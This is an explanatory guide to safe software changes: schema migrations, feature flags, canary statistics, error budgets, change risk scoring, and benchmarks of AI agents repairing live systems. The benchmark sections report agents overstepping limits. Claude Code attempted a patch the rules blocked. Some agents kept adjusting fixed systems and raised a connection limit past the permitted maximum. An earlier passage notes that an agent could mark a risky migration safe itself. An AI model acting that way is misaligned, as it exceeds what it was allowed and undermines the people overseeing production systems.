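The alternative is to keep both the old and new columns, move every program to the new one, and only then delete the old one. Engineers call this expand and contract, or parallel change. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk. Hodgson describes four phases, and Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) describes six. The version below adds a separate comparison step.

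| Step | What changes | What going back would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | The table gains an empty `list_price` | Nothing |
| 2. Write to both | New code puts the same value in both columns but still reads `price` | No prices, though the old code will leave gaps in `list_price` |
| 3. Copy the old rows | A script fills in `list_price` for past orders | Only the copying work |
| 4. Compare | A query counts rows where the columns differ | Nothing |
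| 5. Switch reads | Programs read `list_price` but still write both | Nothing, because `price` is still complete |
| 6. Stop writing the old column | Programs write only `list_price` | Code that reads `price` finds no value for orders placed since this step |
| 7. Delete the old column | The table loses `price` | Any release that uses `price` stops working |

The new column has to accept missing values, because past orders have none and the old servers will keep adding rows without one. Adding the column can still block checkouts, because the command needs brief exclusive use of the table. It may have to wait for a long finance report to finish, and checkouts then queue behind it. Strong Migrations recommends a short limit on this wait, after which the command is cancelled and checkouts can continue.

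At step 2, the team must find every program that writes to the table. If customer service adds the goodwill lines with its own program, that program will fill in only `price`. The team can change the program to fill in `list_price` too, or add a trigger, a database rule that copies `price` into `list_price` whenever a row is written. Microsoft prefers to put this logic in the application but accepts a trigger when several programs write to the table. Agile Data, a guide to changing databases in small steps, sets a removal date for such a trigger.

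Copying can begin once all 20 servers write to both columns. If it started earlier, servers still running the old code could leave the new column empty in rows the script had already passed. Updating all 40 million order lines in a single command could block other work, so the script copies 1,000 at a time. That makes 40,000 batches, which take just over an hour at a tenth of a second each.

The query at step 4 has to look for missing values as well as rows where `price <> list_price`. In SQL, the language used to query the database, comparing a number with a missing value gives neither true nor false, so the comparison alone would skip the rows that the script failed to fill. If the team forgot about the goodwill lines, this check finds them before any program relies on the new column.

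Step 5 may reveal programs that nobody knew were reading `price`. Checking the database's record of recent queries is a safer way to find them than blocking access to the column, which Microsoft warns "turns discovery into an outage". Since the finance program runs monthly, the team should watch the record for at least a full month.

Martin Soles, a reader of Microsoft's article, pointed out a problem with step 6. If the database requires every row to have a `price`, new orders fail as soon as the code stops supplying one. Jerry Nixon, who wrote the article, agreed. He thought it cleaner to let the column be empty than to give it a default value, because a default could hide programs that still use the column. With a default of zero, a forgotten refund program that still reads `price` would pay customers nothing and report no error. A trigger left over from step 2 could be worse, because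 it would copy the empty `price` over the correct `list_price`.

Suppose the team finds a fault two days after step 6, when 14,400 orders have no `price`. It can safely return to the release from step 5, which reads `list_price`. To go back further, it must first copy the missing values from `list_price` into `price`.

Step 7 of this rename, which deletes the old column, is the first step that can't easily be undone. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* spreads the deletion of a column over three releases because it is hard to reverse. Running programs may have cached the table's list of columns, so even code that no longer uses the deleted column can fail. GitLab's sample script for undoing the deletion restores the column but not its contents. The shop's prices would still exist in `list_price`, so the team could rebuild the old column, but not quickly during an outage.

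Other changes can reach that point much sooner. In Hodgson's example, a blogging platform replaces a yes-or-no "published" column with three states: draft, members only and public. The old column can't represent a members-only post, so if the team goes back to it, they must either show paid posts to everyone or hide them from the people who paid. The team can no longer revert cleanly once the first blogger publishes a members-only post, even though the old column is still there.

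Hodgson estimates that a practised team can complete the whole process in an hour or two if it can deploy at any time, or in a month or two if it deploys every two weeks. The shop would also have to wait for finance, the warehouse and customer service. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to finish the clean-up, because they usually get the benefits before it. According to Strong Migrations, small tables with little traffic may not need such care.

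An agent could write almost all of the commands for these seven steps. People still have to confirm that every outside program has moved, and then authorise the deletion. Strong Migrations blocks a risky command until somebody marks it as safe in the code. An agent can add that mark too, so the team needs a rule that a person must approve the mark.

*Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) had models redesign database layouts and checked, among other things, whether the new tables could be joined to recover the original data. A plain prompt scored 0.482 on that check, and a group of specialised agents scored 0.891. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the closest known example translated databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL better than any of the tested systems based on a language model.

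*Schemas That Hold* (2026) best supports dividing the work between agents and people. Its agents proposed how to load scientific tables into a database, ordinary code checked and carried out the proposals, and people decided what went in. Across 25 runs, the system caught every faulty first proposal and repaired all but one, which a human reviewer fixed. None of these experiments changed a database while customers were using it, so they don't show whether an agent could carry out the seven steps safely in the shop.

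### Switching new code on and off

A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release. At step 5, the team could release code that reads `list_price` when the flag is on and `price` when it is off. If something goes wrong, the team turns the flag off instead of replacing the program on 20 servers.

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, says a flag for releasing new code should generally last no more than a week or two. Other flags, such as a switch that turns off product recommendations when the site is overloaded, can last for years. *Feature Flag*, on Martin Fowler's website, recommends checking the flag only where users enter the new feature. For discount codes, that could mean using the flag to hide the code box on the checkout page instead of checking it in every pricing function.

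The team has to test the code with the flag on and off, since it may need either setting. Ten flags have 1,024 possible combinations, but Hodgson argues that most flags don't affect one another. The most important test uses the settings the team expects in production. The team should also test those settings with the new features turned off. An agent can add the flag and write these tests, but someone responsible for the product should decide which customers get the feature.

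Turning off a flag, like a rollback, leaves stored data unchanged, so the shop would still have to handle returns from the 400 discounted orders.

Old flags also cause trouble if nobody removes them. Hodgson cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million partly through poor management of its flags. Some teams give each flag an expiry date and write a test that fails if the flag still exists after that date. Removing expired flags is a natural job for an agent, although the agents that cleaned up obsolete code in *RepoClean* also broke working features.

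### Replacing an old program piece by piece

Some changes are too big for a single flag, such as replacing the shop's entire refund program. Martin Fowler warns in *Strangler Fig* (2024) that building a complete replacement and then switching over usually fails. The replacement takes a long time to build while users wait for new features, the old program's behaviour is hard to work out, and much of it is no longer wanted. Fowler prefers to replace an old system gradually, a method he named after a vine that grows around a tree until the vine can stand on its own.

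The shop's team could put a small routing program in front of the refund program. At first, it would send only refunds for discounted orders to the new program, then add ordinary returns, and later orders with goodwill lines. If one kind of refund went wrong, the router would send that kind back to the old program. The team will eventually throw the router away, but Fowler argues that the lower risk and earlier benefits justify the extra code. *Branch By Abstraction* (2014) applies a similar idea within a program by putting a layer of code between a component and everything that uses it.

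Agents can write a replacement faster, which weakens one of Fowler's objections to replacing everything at once, but the old program's undocumented behaviour is still a problem. Gradual replacement may also suit agents better, because they did best on small programs in the build-from-scratch tests. People still need to decide which results the business wants and which old behaviour it can drop.

Before the new program pays any refunds, the team can run it on copies of real requests. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that runs the old and new code on the same request, records any differences in their answers and running times, and returns the old code's answer. GitHub (2023) used it while replacing the code for rebases, which reapply a developer's changes on top of a newer version of a project. Engineers first ran their tests, then tried the new code on every open pull request in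 GitHub's own main repository, and then compared the old and new code on live requests.

For refunds, the new program must calculate each amount without paying it, or customers will receive their money twice. Suppose the programs disagree on 40 of 10,000 refunds. In 37 cases the customer used a discount code, and the old program paid too much. The other three amounts differ by a cent, and finance has to say which rounding rule is correct. An agent can set up the comparison and sort the differences by likely cause, but it shouldn't assume the old answer is right. The comparison covers only the requests that arrive while it is running, so if it runs for a week in March, it may not include any Christmas returns.

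Copied or simulated traffic can also show whether the servers will cope with the load. *Decoupling deployment and release feature toggles* quotes Facebook's account of preparing to offer chat to 70 million users. Before the launch, Facebook pages connected to the chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing users anything.

### Planning the way back

The team should write its rollback plan before the release. Hilton reports that Google's engineers treat rollbacks as normal, so they return to the previous version first and investigate afterwards. Engineers make mistakes when they rush to repair the new version under pressure, and Google has seen such repairs make things worse.

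When a new feature needs a change to the database, Hilton recommends an extra release before the feature's own. If the current version is v, version v+1 adds no features but can handle the new database layout. The team releases v+1, changes the database and then releases v+2 with the feature. If v+2 fails, the team goes back to v+1 and keeps the new database layout. For the discount codes, v+1 would display discounted orders correctly but not accept any codes, so after a rollback the order that cost €30 would still show €30.

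The plan also has to allow for rollbacks by other teams. The new refund program might need something that the checkout team added in its latest release, and that team could roll back the release the next day. Hilton suggests waiting for one more checkout release, so that rolling back one version doesn't remove the addition.

Teams also need to practise rolling back. Hilton advises a team that hasn't done so for a few weeks to roll back on purpose while the current version is working well. Scripts that undo database changes need extra attention, because Strong Migrations doesn't check them unless the team turns that option on. An agent can write an undo script for each step, run it on a copy of the database and compare the contents before and after, since comparing only the table's layout would miss the empty column that GitLab's script leaves behind.

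Google's launch guidance recommends naming a person for each action and planning a contingency measure for the risks in each step. Those people need the authority to stop the launch. They may have to decide whether to leave checkouts broken for an hour or roll back and lose an hour of orders. Scripts also can't recall emails or payments that have already gone out.

### Getting a review from someone who knows the system

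Google set up a team in 2004 to review launches and approve those it considered safe. Its roughly five engineers handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years. Its checklist questions were simple, and each was supposed to have a good reason, ideally a past disaster. Yet new members needed about six months of training to understand those reasons. An agent can complete the checklist and point out missing answers, but approval should come from someone who knows how the system has failed before and didn't write the change.

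Wright describes how, as Google's tools made large edits easy, a single engineer could create work for reviewers across the company, so Google added a light approval process for such edits. Coding agents are likely to make this problem more common. Google also created a short checklist for low-risk launches, such as those that needed no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of launch reviews fell into the low-risk group. The shop could likewise require a quick review for adding the empty column and a named person's approval for deleting the old one.

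## Releasing a change in stages and deciding when to stop

Even a reviewed change with a rehearsed rollback can fail once customers start using it, partly because a test environment never matches the live system exactly (Google, *Canarying Releases*). Many teams therefore release in stages. They first send a small share of traffic to the new version, called the canary, and widen the release only if the canary does well.

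A canary is an experiment. The new version handles some requests while the old version handles a control group, and the team compares their errors and delays over the same period. Comparing the new version with the previous day's figures would be less reliable, because customers may behave differently on a Monday than on a Sunday. The team also needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. That increase could pass for ordinary variation on a graph of the whole service.

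The team should decide beforehand which results will make it widen the release, hold it or roll it back, since it is easy to explain away a bad number when everyone wants to ship. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool built by Netflix and Google, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75. A team could widen the release at 95 or above, hold it between 75 and 95, and roll it back below 75.

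### How many requests a canary needs

Let p₀ be the old version's error rate and p₁ the new version's. The number of requests needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. If both versions are equally reliable, the test will still report a difference in 5% of comparisons, and half of those will look like a rise in errors. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means the test detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%:

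n = 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

If the service handles 1,000 requests a second, a 1% canary receives ten of them and needs about 39 minutes. Larger faults show up much sooner:

| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests in each group | Time at 10 requests a second | Extra failures in the canary | Extra failures if everyone had the new version for that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | Under 2 minutes | 10 | 950 |
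| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes | 23 | 2,350 |
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 46 hours | 165 | 16,500 |

A 10% canary would collect 23,500 requests in four minutes and cause the same 23 or so extra failures. The smaller canary helps most when a fault is severe and people are slow to react. If the new version fails every request and the team needs five minutes to withdraw it, a 1% canary fails 3,000 requests, a 10% canary fails 30,000 and a full release fails 300,000.

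The formula assumes that failures are independent. If a customer reloads the same broken page ten times, those ten failures provide less evidence than ten independent failures would, so real canaries often need more traffic than the formula gives.

The ten-year-old shop has far less traffic. It takes about 7,200 orders a day, so one of its 20 servers handles about 360. At that rate, the team would need 65 days to detect a doubling of failed checkouts from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the new version failed a fifth of checkouts, though, the team would need only about thirty attempts, or two hours of traffic, to detect it. A small business can use a canary to catch severe faults, but it has to look for subtle ones in other ways, such as running old and new code on the same requests.

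### Checking early and going back automatically

Few engineers will wait 39 minutes before looking at the results. The usual significance test is valid only for one look at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking ten times as the data come in, and stopping at the first significant difference, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

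*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's developers did this with the company's own canary tool. Lindon and colleagues replaced the usual test with a sequential one, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often developers check the results, so a release can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A second rule ends the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, because otherwise the canary for a good release might run forever.

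Lindon and colleagues also compare the whole range of results instead of only the average. Netflix measures how long a video takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making the slowest starts much slower, which would most affect viewers with poor connections, who already wait longest.

Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. If a team tests 12 unrelated measurements at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to get worse is 26%, even when nothing has changed. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen measurements at most and favouring those that track problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice, because it can rise without harming anyone.

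Once a team trusts the comparison, software can act on it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that was evaluating hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The release tool sets up the canary and requests an evaluation, and the service returns pass or fail. The tool then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. The service needs at least five minutes of data. At ten requests a second, that is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.5%, but not to 0.2%.

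The service learns from past releases which variations are normal. If an engineer keeps retrying a harmful release, the service eventually classifies the bad behaviour as normal. Some engineers also ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more such outages among groups that don't use it. This difference is encouraging but not conclusive, because groups that adopt such a tool may be more careful anyway. The developers considered measuring the benefit by ignoring some failed verdicts at random, but expected the results to be too noisy.

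### What a canary misses

Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at three in the morning won't reveal them, and one that runs on a normal busy day may not either. On Christmas Eve 2011, a Google service that supplies satellite images received 25 times its usual peak traffic because people were following Santa's journey on a map.

A canary can also miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If one request in 100,000 triggers a fault, a canary of 23,500 requests has only a 21% chance of including such a request. Even then, a single failure wouldn't stand out among the 23 or so that the old version would produce anyway. Jobs that run at the end of the month won't run during a 39-minute canary. For long jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes.

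Corrupted data may cause no errors at first. Suppose the shop's new version stores the wrong discount on some orders. Each checkout succeeds, so the canary looks healthy, and customers discover the fault weeks later when they return something. The bad data can also affect the control group, because all 20 servers use the same database. If the old version crashes when it reads the bad rows, both groups get worse and the comparison shows little difference. The team therefore needs fixed error limits and separate checks on the stored data, as well as the comparison.

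According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Some incidents have nothing to do with a release, so this doesn't mean that canaries miss three-quarters of faulty releases.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, mentioned earlier in connection with old flags, lost $460 million in 45 minutes after a release in stages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

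Knight needed new code in its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market, to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August 2012. Engineers reused a flag that had once turned on Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but whose code was still on its servers. In 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted completed trades, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop once it had filled an order.

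Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight, and no second person checked. When the programme began, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. The router made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

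The staged installation offered little protection because nobody was comparing the servers. The programme hadn't started yet, so the early stages probably handled none of the orders that would have exposed the fault. Once trading opened, counting the orders that entered and left each server would have identified the eighth server as faulty almost at once, but Knight had no such check on the router. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled". They weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

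Knight's attempt to roll back the release made things worse. Engineers restored the previous version on the seven working servers, but orders kept arriving with the flag set, which made that version run Power Peg too. The router also had no automatic stop. Unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier mistake in October 2011, when staff accidentally used test data in live trading at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

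### Error budgets and freezes

Google's teams use a written limit on failures to decide when a service needs more caution. They set a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days, and call the remaining 0.1% the error budget. In minutes of complete failure, it is:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

A fault that causes 20% of the new version's requests to fail would use up this budget in 3.6 hours if everyone had that version, or in three days if only a 5% canary did. The service in the earlier calculation already fails 0.1% of requests on an ordinary day, so a 99.9% target would leave it no room for a faulty release.

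Google's *Embracing Risk* argues against a target of 100% reliability because each further gain costs more and users on unreliable phones or networks can't tell the difference. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900 if every request is equally valuable. Product managers set the target, and developers may keep releasing while some of the error budget, the amount of failure the target allows, is left. As it runs low, developers have their own reason to test more or release less often. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release.

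The budget treats every failed request alike, which is a serious limitation. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, engineers would be right to shut down the whole service until they had fixed it. The shop's incorrect refunds wouldn't use any of the budget, because the refund program records each one as a success.

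Under *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, equal to about eight minutes of complete failure, requires a written review. The review must include at least one top-priority task that addresses the underlying cause, which Knight's narrow response in 2011 did not do.

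According to Thurgood's policy, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a freeze should reduce outages, but the delayed changes cause trouble later. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) report in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* that Google expects an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze, when all the waiting changes reach users. They see a freeze as a last resort and want developers to spend it on reliability instead of preparing more features. Some companies let product managers override a freeze for an important launch. Hilton and colleagues recommend making these overrides scarce and reviewing each one.

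### Scoring the risk of each change

A full freeze blocks low-risk changes, such as a corrected comment, along with risky ones, such as a rewritten payment system. Meta has tried to separate the two by predicting which changes will cause a severe incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this, using 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused a severe incident. The simplest model used facts such as how many files a change touched, how experienced its author was and whether the files had been involved in earlier incidents. The best was a language model trained first on Meta's past changes and then on which of them had caused incidents.

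| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught at random | Simple model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model does far better than chance, but most of the changes it flags are harmless. Holding back the 10% it rates riskiest delays about 18,100 changes to catch 129 harmful ones, or one in 140. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which changes people should look at than for deciding which are faulty.

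Meta used a simpler score in its winter 2023 freeze. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report that it held back only 16% of changes, and engineers could still release some of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes went in and there were 52% fewer outages, or about a third as many outages per change. Other differences between the two winters may explain some of the improvement. In a fairer comparison, on past data, rules written by Meta's experts, which listed the most sensitive files, would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught about 38% of incidents. The model would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same number of changes.

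A high risk score doesn't show what makes a change dangerous. In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause outages. Mockus and colleagues think this is because engineers already review and test the risky parts more, so the finding is not a reason to review less.

In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested risk scores on 2,980 past changes at Prime Video, which freezes releases during live sport. Code complexity was a much better predictor than the size of the change, whereas at Meta the number of changed lines was a strong predictor and complexity added almost nothing. A company therefore probably has to build its score from its own incidents.

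Kurup and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the changes directly. It found about 78% of the harmful ones, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. A conventional statistical model found about 79%, and 93% of its warnings were correct. That 93% is not directly comparable with Meta's one in 140, because harmful changes made up 5% of this data and only 0.17% of Meta's. The Prime Video test also mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from incidents that happened after the changes it was tested on, whereas Meta tested only on changes made after those it trained on. Prime Video's score had not yet been shown to work in a live release.

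### More changes than the experiments can handle

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the company submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. If the share of faulty changes stays the same, each fault must do about a third less damage on average to keep the service within its error budget. Freezes also become harder to manage, because agents can keep writing code during a freeze and the backlog grows faster.

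Canaries can limit the damage from each change, whoever wrote it. Dauginis and Chen recommend them for this reason in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, and their company, CloudKitchens, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. But Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. A service can therefore run at most 36 a day at 39 minutes each. A team that releases 30 versions a day would need about 45 if its output rose by 51%.

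The team could put several changes into each release, but then a failed canary doesn't show which change caused the failure. With ten changes in a release, the team can test half of them, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on. This may take four more canaries, or over two and a half hours, and the search can fail if the fault appears only when two changes are together.

Another option is to put each change behind its own feature flag and give it to a separately chosen random 1% of customers. Every other change then affects the canary and its control group about equally, so the team can run many experiments at once. This method is weak at finding changes that conflict with each other, because only one customer in 10,000 gets both changes in any given pair. At 1,000 requests a second, each pair receives about 235 requests in 39 minutes, and there are 45 pairs to check with ten simultaneous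 changes and 190 with twenty. Random selection also can't isolate changes that write to the same database, since one faulty change may damage data that all customers' requests depend on.

More releases also mean more false alarms. Suppose 1% of new versions double the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% and the rest are fine. In 1,000 canaries, the test above would catch eight of the ten faulty versions but also raise about 25 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four would be real. A team with ten releases a week might investigate every alarm, but a team with 1,000 a day would be tempted to override them, as some of Google's engineers did.

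Meta has responded by giving less human attention to changes that look safe. Its system, RADAR, combines the risk score with fixed rules and a language model's review, and can approve some changes without a person. Each set of instructions for Meta's own coding agent has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. RADAR had approved and merged over 331,000 changes by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of others, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

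Those ratios suggest that RADAR is good at picking changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Because it picks such changes, the ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. The count of incidents also depends on tracing each one to the right change, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge is harder when several changes go in close together.

The scores may also need rebuilding as agents write more of the code. Meta's simple model treated the number of changes an author had made as a sign of experience, but an agent can make thousands in a few weeks without learning from them.

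## How well agents diagnose and repair a running system

When a bad release gets past the canary, an on-call engineer usually has to repair the system while customers are using it. Suppose the ten-year-old shop releases a pricing function that opens a database connection for every discount code and never closes it. An hour later the database has no connections left, and the on-call engineer receives 14 alerts in five minutes about failed checkouts, stuck refunds and a growing queue of unpacked orders.

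The engineer first works out which alerts belong together. Thirteen come from the database problem, and one is about a full disk on an unrelated server. The engineer then looks for the cause. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta consider several explanations at once and look for evidence that distinguishes them. A release just before the trouble began may be the cause, but if undoing it doesn't restore the service, something else must be wrong too. A log search that finds no errors may count against an explanation, but one that times out isn't evidence either way.

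The engineer can then roll back the release to remove the fault, raise the database's connection limit to delay further failures, or write a new fix that closes the connections properly. Rollback is normally the safest choice, but Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE* that it becomes riskier as agents speed up development at Google, because it may also remove dozens of other changes, including security fixes. They recommend switching off the faulty code with feature flags or quickly writing a targeted repair.

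After acting, the engineer has to confirm that the system has recovered. Checkouts should succeed, the number of connections should stay level, and the warehouse queue should empty.

### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems of this kind. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for keeping services running. The benchmark, first published in May, runs test applications on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, while simulated users send requests. Most problems contain one fault. The agent submits a diagnosis, which a language model marks against a checklist, and then attempts a repair. Automatic checks test whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

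Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 72.6% of the problems correctly. Stratus, a specialised operations agent using the same model, repaired 78.5%. Claude Code succeeded at both diagnosis and repair in 60.7% of runs, compared with 54.8% for Stratus and 53.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4.

Agents sometimes repaired a system despite misdiagnosing the problem. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 62% of the runs in which its diagnosis was wrong, either because a familiar fix happened to work or because it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else.

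The agents did much worse on 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks left out. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, and Codex 15.4%. In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither examined the disk.

Another problem combined a 50-millisecond time limit on requests with up to 30 retries. A brief shortage of processing power made requests time out, and the retries then kept the system overloaded after the shortage ended. Agents usually found the retry settings or the lack of capacity, but never explained how the two interacted.

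### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on continuous diagnosis and repair. The benchmark injects about sixty faults in an hour into one of three live test applications, then monitors the application for another half hour. Some faults are plausible code changes that passed the service's own tests before release. The agent isn't told when a fault begins. It starts up every two minutes, reads all the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to act. Its notes carry over to the next session.

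The score gives each fault up to three points of progress:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

Here a is 1 if the agent matched the fault to the right alerts, b is 1 if it named the faulty service and exactly what was wrong with it, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempted a forbidden action, d is 1 and the score halves.

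In one run, the benchmark set the checkout service of a test shop to use a version of its program that didn't exist. The fault began at minute 62, while four others were active. An agent called Keep-agent grouped the alerts, identified the cause and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark itself removed the fault. So a, b and c were all 1, and the fault earned (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1. In a run of sixty faults, that adds 1.67 points to the score.

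Claude Code faced the same type of fault in another application. It identified the affected service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's rules blocked. It made the right rollback at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the service had recovered. Because c was 0, Claude Code could earn at most two-thirds of a point for this fault.

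Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model. Six of the results were:

| Method | Model | Matched to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
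| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

An agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired none would score 67. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, so nearly all the points scored came from diagnosis. Runbook, a fixed list of rules such as "roll back if errors rise", had that repair rate and came second.

The researchers chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they are cheap enough to run on a large volume of alerts. Both were weaker than the leading models of autumn 2026, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and, from November, Claude Fable 5.2. The best score of 41.3 therefore doesn't show how well the leading models would do.

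### Repairs that have to last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) includes the stronger models. It gave agents an hour for each of 20 repair tasks. Six tasks use the open-source business program ERPNext, one uses the shop software Saleor, and 13 use a Slack-like messaging application that the researchers built.

To test a repair, the benchmark measures errors, delays and completed requests under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. The agent must also have preserved protected data and changed only what the task allowed, so emptying a queue to silence an alert would fail.

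| Model | Repairs passing both sets of checks | 95% interval | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 43–74% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 39–69% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 30–59% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 26–53% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 24–52% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 23–49% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 20–42% | $1.97 |
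| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 17–40% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 15–39% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 14–38% | $1.49 |

These figures average over several reasoning settings. The paper's summary reports 64.3% for GPT-6 Astra's best setting, but its results by task show 36 passes in 60 attempts, or 60%. With only 20 tasks, differences this small mean little. The two leading models succeeded on different tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved one task in all 15 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed it every time. Opus 5.5 solved another in 87% of attempts, and Astra never did.

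Agents often made the right repair and still failed. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% passed. In 340 of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog remained. In another 329, it failed a safety check, often by continuing to adjust a system it had already fixed. Some agents raised a connection limit correctly and then raised it again, past the permitted maximum.

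More reasoning helped only slightly. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

### Why some results are so much better than others

Overlapping faults make repair harder. In SRE-Marathon, about six faults were active at once on average, so an agent had roughly 18 seconds per fault in each session. Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, on shorter schedules. It repaired half of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% when there were about sixty. However, the faults in the shorter runs stayed active until the end, so the agent also had more time to repair them.

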